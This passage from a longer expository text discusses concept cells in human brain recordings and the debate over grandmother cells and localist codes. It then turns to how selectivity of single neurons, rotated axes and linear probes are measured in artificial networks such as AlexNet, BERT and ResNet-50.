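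Researchers disagree about what the Aniston cell codes for. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, suggest that it probably responded to the concept of *Friends*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reply that it did not respond to other members of the cast, and think the response reflects a personal association between Aniston and Kudrow. This is the disjunction problem again, since "Aniston or Kudrow" fits the responses as well as any more natural description. What a cell responds to may also change. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment in which researchers found cells that responded to one thing, then showed the patients edited pictures that combined it with something new, such as Aniston in front of the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, cells began to respond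 to the new item as well.

Working out what a cell encodes is in one respect easier in human patients than in artificial networks, because patients can say what they think they are seeing. One cluster of cells responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India, and the patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House. The patient's answer is evidence of the mistake independent of the recording, so there is good reason to label the cells "Sydney Opera House" rather than "Opera House or Baha'i Temple". Kubska and Kamiński report a similar result with pictures that blended the faces of Whoopi Goldberg and Bob Marley. A cell that normally fired at Goldberg responded strongly when the patient recognised the ambiguous face as Goldberg, but not when the patient saw Marley.

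### What a hundred pictures imply

Researchers now usually call these neurons concept cells. The number they find suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing. In a typical session, researchers record from up to a hundred cells, show about a hundred pictures and find that around fifteen cells respond to at least one picture. If the patient could recognise 10,000 things and each cell stood for exactly one of them, the chance that a given cell's thing was among the hundred pictures would be 1 per cent. The researchers would then expect to find about one responsive cell rather than fifteen.

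If each cell responds to a fraction *a* of everything the patient can recognise, the chance that it responds to at least one of a hundred pictures is 1 − (1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 15 per cent when *a* is about 0.16 per cent, so each cell would respond to about 16 of the 10,000 things. Each thing would also activate, on average, the same fraction of cells, because *a* is the share of all cell–thing pairs that produce a response. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons, so an average thing would activate about 1.6 million of them.

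*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), by Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, used a fuller statistical analysis. According to Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), it put *a* between 0.2 and 1 per cent. If *a* is 0.5 per cent and a person can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. Quian Quiroga and three co-authors also gave the range of 50 to 150 in 2008, and estimated that each familiar thing activates about two million cells.

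These figures may be too high, for two reasons. Researchers choose pictures of relatives, favourite celebrities and other things familiar to the patient, and more cells seem to respond to these than to less familiar things. The most selective cells are also the easiest to miss, because they rarely fire. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe a cell that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal but produced only about 1 per cent of the spikes recorded on its wire. Its response became visible only after they sorted the spikes by shape.

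These biases might explain why so many cells responded. If each cell stood for only one thing, 15 per cent of all the cells would have to stand for the hundred pictured things. An even division among 10,000 things would give them 1 per cent, so they would need fifteen times their even share. That isn't impossible for close relatives and favourite actors. But the responsive cells and clusters in the 2005 study responded, on average, to about 3 per cent of the pictures in the morning session, or roughly three pictures each. That is hard to reconcile with each cell standing for one thing, unless the three pictures usually fall under one broader concept.

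The estimate also lets us calculate how much an observer can learn from one cell. If a cell responds to 0.5 per cent of 10,000 equally likely things, its firing narrows the possibilities to 50. This supplies about 7.6 of the 13.3 bits of information needed to identify one thing among 10,000. If a second cell with an unrelated set of 50 also fires, an average of only about 0.25 other things remain possible. This fits the claim by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that a very small number of neurons could be enough to identify a person. In practice, more would be needed, because cells are noisy and two cells that respond to Aniston may well both respond to Kudrow.

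An average can hide large differences between cells. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, calculated that a grandmother-cell code could store information efficiently, contrary to its reputation, but would need other cells with a distributed code alongside it. They concluded from the 2005 data that there are two populations of cells. If so, many of the responses could come from a less selective population, and the average would be a poor measure of the most selective cells.

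There is good evidence that information in the same region is also distributed across many neurons. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed 25 patients 100 images from ten categories and trained classifiers on the combined activity of many cells. The classifiers recognised the categories in images not used for training. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) describes recordings from 721 hippocampal neurons, in which information about five visual categories was spread over many neurons. So a patient's medial temporal lobe can contain a cell selective for one actress while a classifier decodes broad categories from the population around it.

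### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

In 2009 the psychologist Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* that findings like these support localist models of the mind, in which single units stand for familiar words, faces and objects. Many psychologists had assumed that neuroscience favoured distributed models. Bowers wrote that what matters is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", and thought his opponents were wrong to test whether it responds to more than one thing.

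In a well-known model of reading, a unit can respond to two words and still stand for only one. The model has a layer of units for letters in particular positions and a layer above with one unit per word. When the input is "blur", the "blur" unit becomes strongly active, but the "blue" unit also becomes partly active because the words share letters. On this view, a weaker response to Kudrow would not by itself show that the Aniston cell codes for her.

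Plaut and McClelland, who defend distributed models, replied that a code is localist only relative to a set of entities, as with the coloured shapes in Olah's example. The letter layer of the reading model is localist for letters and distributed for words. They also objected that Bowers had never defined "codes for", and their best guess was that he meant where the network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, all the knowledge that "time" is a word lies in the connections of one unit, and without that unit the model no longer treats "time" as a word. But Bowers's evidence came from recordings of activity, and the same kind of activity can arise whether the knowledge is concentrated or spread out.

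This objection seems right, and it applies well beyond Bowers. Recording alone cannot show that knowledge of Aniston resides in particular cells. A researcher would have to remove or silence those cells and find that the patient could no longer recognise or remember her. Lettvin's fictional surgeon performs this kind of experiment.

Plaut and McClelland also questioned what recordings of selective neurons show about the rest of the population. In one monkey study, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. That neuron might also have responded to some of the faces the monkey was not shown, which are the faces a localist would say the other 849 neurons stand for. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the sampling estimate might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that a cell that stands for one thing out of *U* responds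 to 1/*U* of all things. For that fraction to be at least 0.2 per cent, *U* can be no more than 500, and people can recognise far more than 500 things.

Their main argument is about which entities a localist unit is supposed to represent. A grandmother is a fairly easy case, because she is one person whom her grandchild meets many times. A slice of toast is harder. Bowers ate a particular slice (they imagine) on the morning of 28 February 2009 and never met it again, so he can't have recognised it with a unit that earlier encounters had dedicated to it. A localist has three options:

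- One unit could stand for toast in general. But toast varies in its bread, its browning and what people spread on it, and the unit would treat slices alike even when the difference matters.
- Each variety could have its own unit. The same difficulty returns, because any variety can be divided further and some of those divisions will matter in some situation.
- Each past slice could have its own unit, and many of these could jointly recognise a new slice. In that case the knowledge that Bowers uses at breakfast is spread over many units, and the code is no longer localist.

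In a distributed code, the patterns for two slices can overlap where the slices are alike and differ elsewhere, and experience can adjust the overlap.

This is a strong argument against a localist theory of recognition in general, but a weaker one against localist cells for a limited set of familiar people, who made up most of the pictures in the 2005 study. The brain could have dedicated cells for familiar people and distributed codes for other things, such as toast. That would still fit the original hypothesis poorly, because the hypothesis was about how people recognise what they see. As Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted, people who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally have trouble with memory but not with perceiving images, so concept cells probably help people remember Aniston rather than recognise her face.

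Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had both worked on the 2005 recordings, also replied to Bowers in 2010 and defended a sparse code. They distinguished the caricature of one cell per concept from the more serious possibility that many cells each respond to only one concept. Nobody can prove the latter, because nobody can test a cell on every concept. The available evidence points against it, since some cells respond to several things. Those things are often related, so one could say that the cell stands for a broader concept, such as the Jedi of *Star Wars*. But without an independent way to decide what counts as a concept, one could say the same of almost any cell.

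Bowers defended his position in a 2010 reply to both comments, *More on grandmother cells and the biological implausibility of PDP models of cognition*. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the approach that McClelland had helped to found. Bowers had described dense codes, in which many units are active for each thing and each unit responds to unrelated things, as a core claim of PDP, so he saw selective neurons as evidence against it. Plaut and McClelland denied that dense codes were a core claim. In their approach a network learns its own code, and tasks such as recognising words and faces tend to produce sparser codes. If they are right, selective neurons don't refute distributed models, but they don't support them much either, because a theory that allows every degree of sparseness predicts little about how selective recorded neurons will be. Bowers later looked for selective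 units in artificial networks as well.

### One kind of cell or two

Barwich considers the grandmother cell a failed but useful idea. She finds it too vague to test, because it was never clear whether the cell was supposed to respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general, or whether a voice or a smell should excite it as well as a face. She also thinks that concept cells work differently. The grandmother cell belonged to a theory in which each stage of vision combines simpler signals into more complex ones until a single object emerges. In her view, concept cells come to respond to a range of things through learned associations.

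Roy (2020), in a commentary also called *The Value of Failure in Science*, answers that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same. The standard descriptions of both mention selectivity, complex concepts, meaning, abstractness and responses that hold across the senses. Learned associations don't distinguish the two, because a cell that responds to both a face and a spoken name must have linked them somehow. Roy also argues that a cell whose activity has a meaning can't be part of a population code, because by definition the activity of a single cell in such a code has no meaning.

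Roy has a good case about the descriptions, but his list omits exclusivity, which Barwich stresses when she says that concept cells respond to more than one thing. If a grandmother cell only has to be selective and invariant, researchers have found some. If it also has to be exclusive, they have not shown that any exist, and the sampling argument makes it unlikely that such cells are common. Roy's argument from definition is less convincing, because a cell that narrows 10,000 possibilities to 50 is informative by itself, but an observer still needs other cells to identify the thing. Roy also cites an estimate that 40 per cent of cells in the medial temporal lobe are abstract. In the 2005 recordings, about 40 per cent of *responsive* signals passed the invariance test, but only 5 per cent of all signals did.

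### Concept cells in different contexts

Recent recordings test whether concept cells also respond the same way when the situation changes. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. If human concept cells did the same, a cell might stand for Aniston in a particular restaurant rather than Aniston in any setting, and an observer would need to know the situation to interpret the cell's response.

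Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, taught nine patients short stories, two about each of two people or places. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into the actor Jackie Chan. Of 737 recorded cells and clusters, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places, and only one of these responded differently in the two stories about that person or place. When the patients retold the stories from memory, the researchers could still examine 22 of the 33, and none responded differently between the two stories. A classifier that used all the activity recorded during learning identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time but the story only 46 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent for each.

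A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small, so Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses in the two stories were statistically equivalent. In at least 95 per cent of cases they were. During learning, both stories used the same picture of the person, which could have made the responses more alike, but the patients saw no such picture when they retold the stories. All the people and places were already familiar, so the result may not extend to new ones.

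In a larger study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found that context had more influence. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, who saw a question such as "Bigger?" and then two pictures to compare. Activity depended on the picture in 597 neurons and on the question in 200, compared with about three question-dependent neurons expected by chance. The two groups were largely separate, but 73 neurons belonged to both. One of these responded only to a picture of a hamburger, and more strongly when the question was which item the patient had last seen in real life. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train after "Brighter?".

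The two studies have consistent results for most concept cells. In the larger one, 88 per cent of the neurons whose response depended on the picture showed no overall effect of the question. The results differ on whether context affects activity elsewhere in the region, and the tasks may explain this. The stories were a background to the person, whereas the patients needed the question to decide what to do with each picture. Bausch and colleagues also used 300 trials per session, which makes small effects easier to detect. For most of these cells, invariance extends beyond pictures and names to at least some changes of situation. Neither study tests exclusivity, since a cell whose response is unaffected by the situation may still respond to many other things.

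Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that the hippocampus stores an episode by activating several concept cells together, rather than by giving each episode its own cells. They reject two recent findings that point the other way. In one study, certain cells were active both when patients imagined a unique episode and when they later recalled it, which suggested that some cells encode whole episodes. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the comparison rested on a single trial and that the patients may just have thought of the same person twice. In the other study, from 2025, researchers proposed that some apparent concept cells respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that each picture appeared only once, that the threshold for a response was low and that the responses came too late to be part of visual perception. They also show a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph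 Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films but look nothing alike, and not to Sylvester Stallone. These objections are reasonable, but Quian Quiroga led the 2005 study and has a stake in the answer, and a single cell doesn't show how common such cells are.

All this evidence comes from recording cells rather than interfering with them. According to University Hospital Bonn (2026), where Bausch works, an important next step is to test whether disrupting the interaction between content and context neurons stops a person from retrieving the right memory or making the right decision.

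## Measuring how selective a single artificial neuron is

Neuroscientists record a tiny sample of a patient's cells and show the patient about a hundred pictures. Researchers who study artificial networks can record every neuron in a layer while the network processes hundreds of thousands of labelled images, so they can check far more directly whether a neuron responds to only one thing. Even so, some report "object detectors" or even grandmother cells and others find neither, partly because they measure selectivity in different ways.

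Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the main measures of selectivity on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team included Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells in the debate about the brain. They recorded 5,210 neurons in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

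### Six measures

In the formulas below, *A* is the set of images that show the concept and "the rest" is every other image. For a given threshold, recall is the share of images in *A* for which the neuron's activity is above the threshold, and specificity is the share of the rest for which it is below.

| Measure | Formula | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Yes if the lowest activity in *A* is higher than the highest activity in the rest | Every image |
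| Precision | Images from *A* among the 60 most active ÷ 60 | The 60 most active images |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | (mean for *A* − mean for the rest) ÷ (mean for *A* + mean for the rest) | Two averages |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | Area that is both active and labelled ÷ area that is either | The most active 0.5 per cent of image positions |
| Recall at perfect precision | Images from *A* more active than all the rest ÷ all images from *A* | The most active image outside *A* |
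| Maximum informedness | Highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold | Every image, at the best threshold |

Localist selectivity is the strictest measure, since a neuron fails it if even one image is badly placed. Precision is much easier to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the precision measure, called a neuron an object detector if its precision was above 0.75.

CCMAS can overstate or understate a neuron's selectivity. Suppose a neuron responds to only one image, a photograph of a dog. Its mean activity for images without dogs is zero, so it scores a perfect 1 for dogs, although it misses every other dog. If its activity is instead 0.9 for every dog and 0.8 for everything else, it separates dogs perfectly but scores only 0.1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.06. Real neurons can also have misleadingly high scores. The hidden neuron in AlexNet with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had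 only 11 images of the relevant class among the 100 that activated it most. Another neuron scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

The overlap score comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the technique behind the airplane neuron that Räz questioned. The technique applies to convolutional layers, where the same neuron operates at many positions across an image and so produces a map of activities. *Network Dissection* sets each neuron's threshold so that the neuron's activity exceeds it at 0.5 per cent of all positions, and counts the neuron as a detector if the overlap score is above 0.04. This is a low cutoff, because an active area and a labelled area of the same size need to share only about 8 per cent of their area to reach it.

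The last two measures in the table come from signal detection, and a neuron scores high on either only if it has few misses and few false alarms. Informedness is 0 if the neuron is equally likely to exceed the threshold for images in *A* and for other images, and 1 if it exceeds the threshold for every image in *A* and no others.

### The Monarch butterfly neuron

One neuron in AlexNet scores high on three measures of selectivity for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, which gives a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS is 0.92 and its maximum informedness is 0.82. But the other Monarch images are spread over the neuron's whole range of activity, and 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images produce no activity at all.

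Gale and colleagues point out that only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs lie above the top-60 threshold, a recall of 5 per cent. This low recall is weaker evidence against selectivity than it seems, because even a perfect Monarch neuron could have only 60 Monarchs among its top 60 images. It does show how little of the class the precision score covers. A lower threshold, the one with the highest informedness, gives stronger evidence, because about 99 in 100 of the images that excite the neuron at that level are not Monarchs.

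A neuron can have both high informedness and so many false alarms because Monarchs are rare. They make up 1,241 of 721,536 images, or about 1 in 581. Since 72 of them produce no activity, at most 94 per cent can exceed a threshold above zero. For an informedness of 0.82, at most about 12 per cent of the other images can then exceed it. If those are the actual rates, about 1,170 Monarchs and more than 86,000 of the 720,295 other images exceed the threshold, so Monarchs are only about 1.3 per cent of the images above it.

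If half of all the images showed Monarchs, nearly nine in ten of the images above the same threshold would be Monarchs. To reach even five in ten in the actual collection, the neuron could respond to only about 1 in 600 of the other images. Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs. The term more often means the share of non-Monarchs that exceed the threshold, which here is at most about 12 per cent, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't mean that the neuron responds to nearly everything.

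The neuron carries information about Monarchs, since an image that activates it above the threshold is nearly eight times as likely to show one as an image picked at random. But the neuron alone can't reliably identify Monarchs. A strict threshold excludes almost all of them, and a lenient one lets in mostly images of other things. Gale and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to some unknown visual property that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

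None of the neurons Gale and colleagues recorded in AlexNet was localist, and the highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found localist neurons, including one for the letter "j", in small recurrent networks trained to remember series of words. They attributed this to the need to keep several items active at once without blending them into an ambiguous pattern. The two-neuron network has this problem when a dog, a car and a tree appear together, whereas AlexNet only has to identify one object at a time. But the recurrent networks were also far smaller than AlexNet, and Gale and colleagues accept that size might explain the difference instead.

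They also examined 49 neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, in the classifier VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1). All of them were more active for buses on average. But for each neuron, at least 40 of the 100 photographs that activated it most did not show a bus, and for the neuron with the highest overlap score in one version of GoogLeNet, none of the 100 did. A neuron may earn a good overlap score by marking the right part of a street scene and still respond more strongly to other kinds of photograph, whereas the label "bus detector" suggests that it both marks buses and responds most strongly to them.

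### Pictures made to excite a neuron

Researchers can also generate images that excite a neuron and ask people what they see. Gale and colleagues made 100 such images for each of 3,299 neurons, using an image generator that kept them fairly realistic. Five or six people looked at each set and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

People saw a common object 71 per cent of the time for neurons in the output layer, which training assigns to one class each, but only about 21 per cent of the time for neurons in the two hidden layers tested. At least four in five viewers agreed that there was a common object for 59 per cent of the output neurons, but for less than 5 per cent of the hidden ones. Even then, the object they named matched the class of the photograph that most activated the hidden neuron in only 34 per cent of cases in one layer and 23 per cent in the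 other. For one neuron, everyone saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but CCMAS gave its preferred class as "monitor".

The instructions told people to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A neuron for stripes would therefore count as uninterpretable, so the low figures for hidden layers don't show that their neurons respond to nothing meaningful. When people do agree on an object, we learn only what excites the neuron most, not how often it misses the object or responds to something else.

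### Why the strongest examples mislead

The choice of dataset can also determine what a neuron seems to encode. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) picked random neurons in BERT's final layer and looked at the ten sentences from each of four datasets that activated each neuron most strongly. Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, and historical events or opening dates when they came from Wikipedia. When they came from novels, the top sentences described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

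Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82 per cent of cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, even if the direction means nothing. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This protects against a label that fits only one dataset, but the top examples from every dataset would still leave out most of what a neuron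 does.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) estimated how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that excite it most. They removed each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed for each image. The 0.2 per cent of images that excited a neuron most accounted for 1.5 per cent of its total effect, on average, and the top tenth accounted for 31 per cent. The strongest examples matter more than typical images, but nearly all of a neuron's effect comes from images outside the top 0.2 per cent.

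Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron's whole range of activity with a weighted sum of concepts, for example a weight times the probability that the image contains a dog, plus another weight times the probability that it contains a pet. They found one neuron that responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also, at lower activity, to dogs. Earlier methods had found only its response to snow. In one layer of ResNet-50, the activity predicted from these descriptions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activity, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. But when they replaced the real activity in the network with the predicted activity, the descriptions scored only 0.07, on a scale where 1 is a perfect substitute and 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activity. They think many neurons have no short description.

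### Guarantees for a neuron's label

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) expresses most of these methods in one mathematical form. A neuron is a function *f* that maps each input to an activity level, and a concept is a function *c* that maps each input to the probability that it has some property. A labelling method uses a measure of similarity between the two, estimates it on a sample of images, and picks the concept from a fixed list that scores highest. Finding a label that fits part of a network is the inverse of training a network to fit human labels, so results from learning theory carry over.

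For example, suppose the measure is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept are both "on" or both "off". With *n* images drawn independently and *k* candidate concepts, every estimated accuracy is within √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*)) of its true value with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and *δ* = 0.05, this margin is 2.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy of the chosen concept is at most 4.6 points below that of the best concept on the list.

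For recall, only the images that show the concept count towards *n*. If the concept appears in one image in a thousand, only ten of the 10,000 images count, and the margin grows to 73 points.

Accuracy gives the tightest guarantee, but it is of little use for rare concepts. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept appears in one in a thousand images, and a neuron is on for 5 per cent of all images, including nine-tenths of those that show the concept. Like the Monarch neuron, it is nearly always wrong when it is on, since fewer than 2 per cent of the images that turn it on show the concept. Its accuracy is still 95 per cent, and a neuron that never turned on would score 99.9 per cent.

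Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the images 100 times, label the neuron each time, and collect the most frequent labels until these cover 95 of the 100 results. They can put a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept, assuming, among other things, that the right concept is on the list of candidates and beats all the others by some fixed margin. If a supposed airplane neuron really responds to shiny tubes, as Räz suggested, and "shiny tube" isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't apply. The bound also treats the 100 results as independent, although all the resamples come from the same images, so a bias in the collection would affect them all. And "right" here means most similar to the neuron's activity, so the method doesn't solve the disjunction problem.

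### Searches in newer models

Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for selective neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers gave the model records of emergency department patients and used diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each neuron and diagnosis, they computed the mutual information between the two, and then the fraction *p* of all neurons that were at least as informative about that diagnosis. The neuron's "surprisal" for the diagnosis is −ln *p*, and its selectivity is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the diagnoses.

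The highest selectivity Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, between one neuron and the diagnosis code for congenital malformations. Most neurons were not selective for anything in particular, and the most selective neuron–diagnosis pair was statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks. They conclude that they did not find grandmother cells.

Even a score of 0.73 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is based on ranks. The neuron's surprisal of 6.13 means that it was the fifth most informative of 2,304 neurons about congenital malformations, but not how much information it carried. Ranking low for other concepts also raises a neuron's selectivity. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up on a newer version of TabPFN, used the mutual information itself instead of ranks and found that fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were significantly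 informative and selective for particular diagnoses. Such scores can be interpreted only in relation to the list of concepts used. Selectivity was higher for the 24 broad categories than for the hundreds of narrower ones, because a neuron's total is split among fewer concepts when the list is short.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied neurons that have a close match in an independently trained model. They used one such neuron, from the language model Pythia-6.9B, to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages. They selected the functions that activated it most, up to the total amount of JavaScript in the collection, which gave an F1 score of 0.98. A random selection scored 0.06, and an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. Because the selection was the same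 size as the JavaScript portion, a high score required avoiding both misses and false alarms, which the Monarch neuron could not do.

This result comes from one neuron, chosen because it looked selective and tested only on code. JavaScript was also much more common than Monarchs. Still, the result refutes any general claim that hidden neurons are poor detectors. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matched neurons grows with model size, but only as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many matched ones, so matched neurons would make up a smaller share of the total.

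Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, 2026) searched for neurons that stand for particular people and places. For each of 200 names, they wrote varied prompts and ranked neurons by the square of their average activity divided by its standard deviation across the prompts, after adjusting for their activity on general text. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same for most variants and misspellings of his name. This is good evidence of invariance, much like the Halle Berry cell's response to her written name. The ranking doesn't test exclusivity, because it never compares a neuron's responses to different people. Yona and colleagues also suppressed and activated these neurons, and the effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the six other models.

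### Rotating the axes

All of these scores depend on which axes a researcher measures along. In the two-neuron network, neuron 1 lies along the dog direction. The table shows neuron 1's activity in each state, and the activity of both neurons after the whole space is rotated by 45 degrees.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
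| Dog | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car | −0.5 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Tree | −0.5 | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.97 |
| Dog and tree | 0.5 | 0.97 | −0.26 |
| Car and tree | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Dog, car and tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the rotation, a threshold of 0.25 on neuron 1 separates dog from non-dog in every state except "all three". After the rotation, no threshold on either neuron does this. Neuron 1, for instance, is −0.26 for a dog with a car but 0.26 for a tree alone. If the eight states are equally common, the maximum informedness for dogs falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and so does recall at perfect precision. The layer still carries exactly as much information as before, because adding the two rotated activities, each with weight 0.71, recovers the original activity of neuron 1. A later layer could do the same.

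Bau and colleagues tested this on a real network by applying random rotations to a layer of 256 neurons in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They counted how many different concepts had a detector. The count fell by 80 per cent, although the next layer could have undone the rotation and produced the same outputs. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant loss in a second network. Earlier researchers had reported no difference, but single neurons in these networks are more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, so what a neuron responds to is not just an accident of the choice of coordinates.

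### When the neuron axes are privileged

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains why a purely linear network, like the toy before its reading step, has no privileged basis. If a network multiplies its input *x* by weights *W*₁ and then *W*₂, inserting any rotation *O* followed by its inverse between them changes the activities in the middle but not the output, since *xW*₁*OO*⁻¹*W*₂ = *xW*₁*W*₂.

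A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU turns the toy's state for a dog and a tree, (0.5, −0.87), into (0.5, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.35, 0.35). Rotating first gives (0.97, −0.26), which ReLU turns into (0.97, 0). Because the order matters, rotating the activities in a ReLU network generally changes what the network computes, so training can favor lining concepts up with particular neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested activation functions that single out a different set of axes. After training, activation vectors clustered around those axes instead of the neurons' own, which supports this explanation.

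A privileged basis is only an incentive, and Elhage and colleagues stress that concepts often don't line up with it, as in superposition.

The case for singling out individual axes is weaker when they are not activities measured straight after a nonlinear function. The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined in BERT are coordinates of the vector that a whole layer passes on, which may be why random directions did just as well. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive test on vectors of this kind in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate in one model to its most similar coordinate in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is small, but the original axes did better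 in all 12 comparisons, and they also matched brain recordings and linguistic properties better than randomly rotated ones. The best possible rotation did better than the original axes. One suggested reason why the original axes beat random ones is that the standard training algorithm adjusts each coordinate separately.

The neurons that Knauer and Rodner studied in TabPFN are also coordinates of the vectors that whole layers output. Knauer and Rodner compared their search with probes that use a few neurons at a time, but not with rotated axes, so a random direction in TabPFN might be just as selective as a single neuron.

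## What a linear probe shows

A linear probe searches every direction in a layer for one that predicts a concept, so its result doesn't depend on the layer's axes. Rotating those axes can make every single neuron a poor predictor of dogs without removing any information about dogs. A probe is therefore a better test than single neurons of whether a layer contains information about a concept in a usable form. It is also an easier test to pass, and a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

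### Fitting and testing a probe

Researchers fit and test a probe in four steps:

1. Run the network on a collection of inputs and record one layer's activation vector for each.
2. Label each vector 1 if the input has the concept and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Fit a logistic regression. This turns the score *w·h* + *b* into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w·h* + *b*))). It then adjusts *w* and *b* to make −log *p* small for the vectors labelled 1 and −log(1 − *p*) small for those labelled 0.
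4. Apply the fitted probe to vectors that played no part in the fitting, and count how often it is right.

Fitting a probe does not change the network. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes to one layer of ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings. They fitted each probe using 50 images with the object and 50 without. On 200 new images, half of them with the object, the probes were right 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

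In the two-neuron network, a probe with weights (1, 0) that predicts "dog" when the score is above 0.25 is right in all eight states except "all three". After the 45-degree rotation, a probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) gives the same scores. If the states are equally common, the probe's informedness therefore stays at 0.75, while the best single neuron's falls to 0.5.

### Why the probe is linear

A more powerful classifier might predict the concept better, but its success would reveal less about the layer. Later layers cannot add information about the input, and a classifier strong enough to recognise dogs from the pixels would also succeed at any layer that preserves the information in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer loses no information, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can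 learn any task from it. Such a probe would be recognising dogs itself, using the layer only as input.

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so it can compute much less by itself than a nonlinear probe can. Each neuron in an ordinary next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so the network could decode in a single step any concept that a linear probe can. This is a good reason to care about linear decodability, but a later layer with a nonlinear step, or several later layers together, could also use information that a linear probe misses.

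### Counting the labellings

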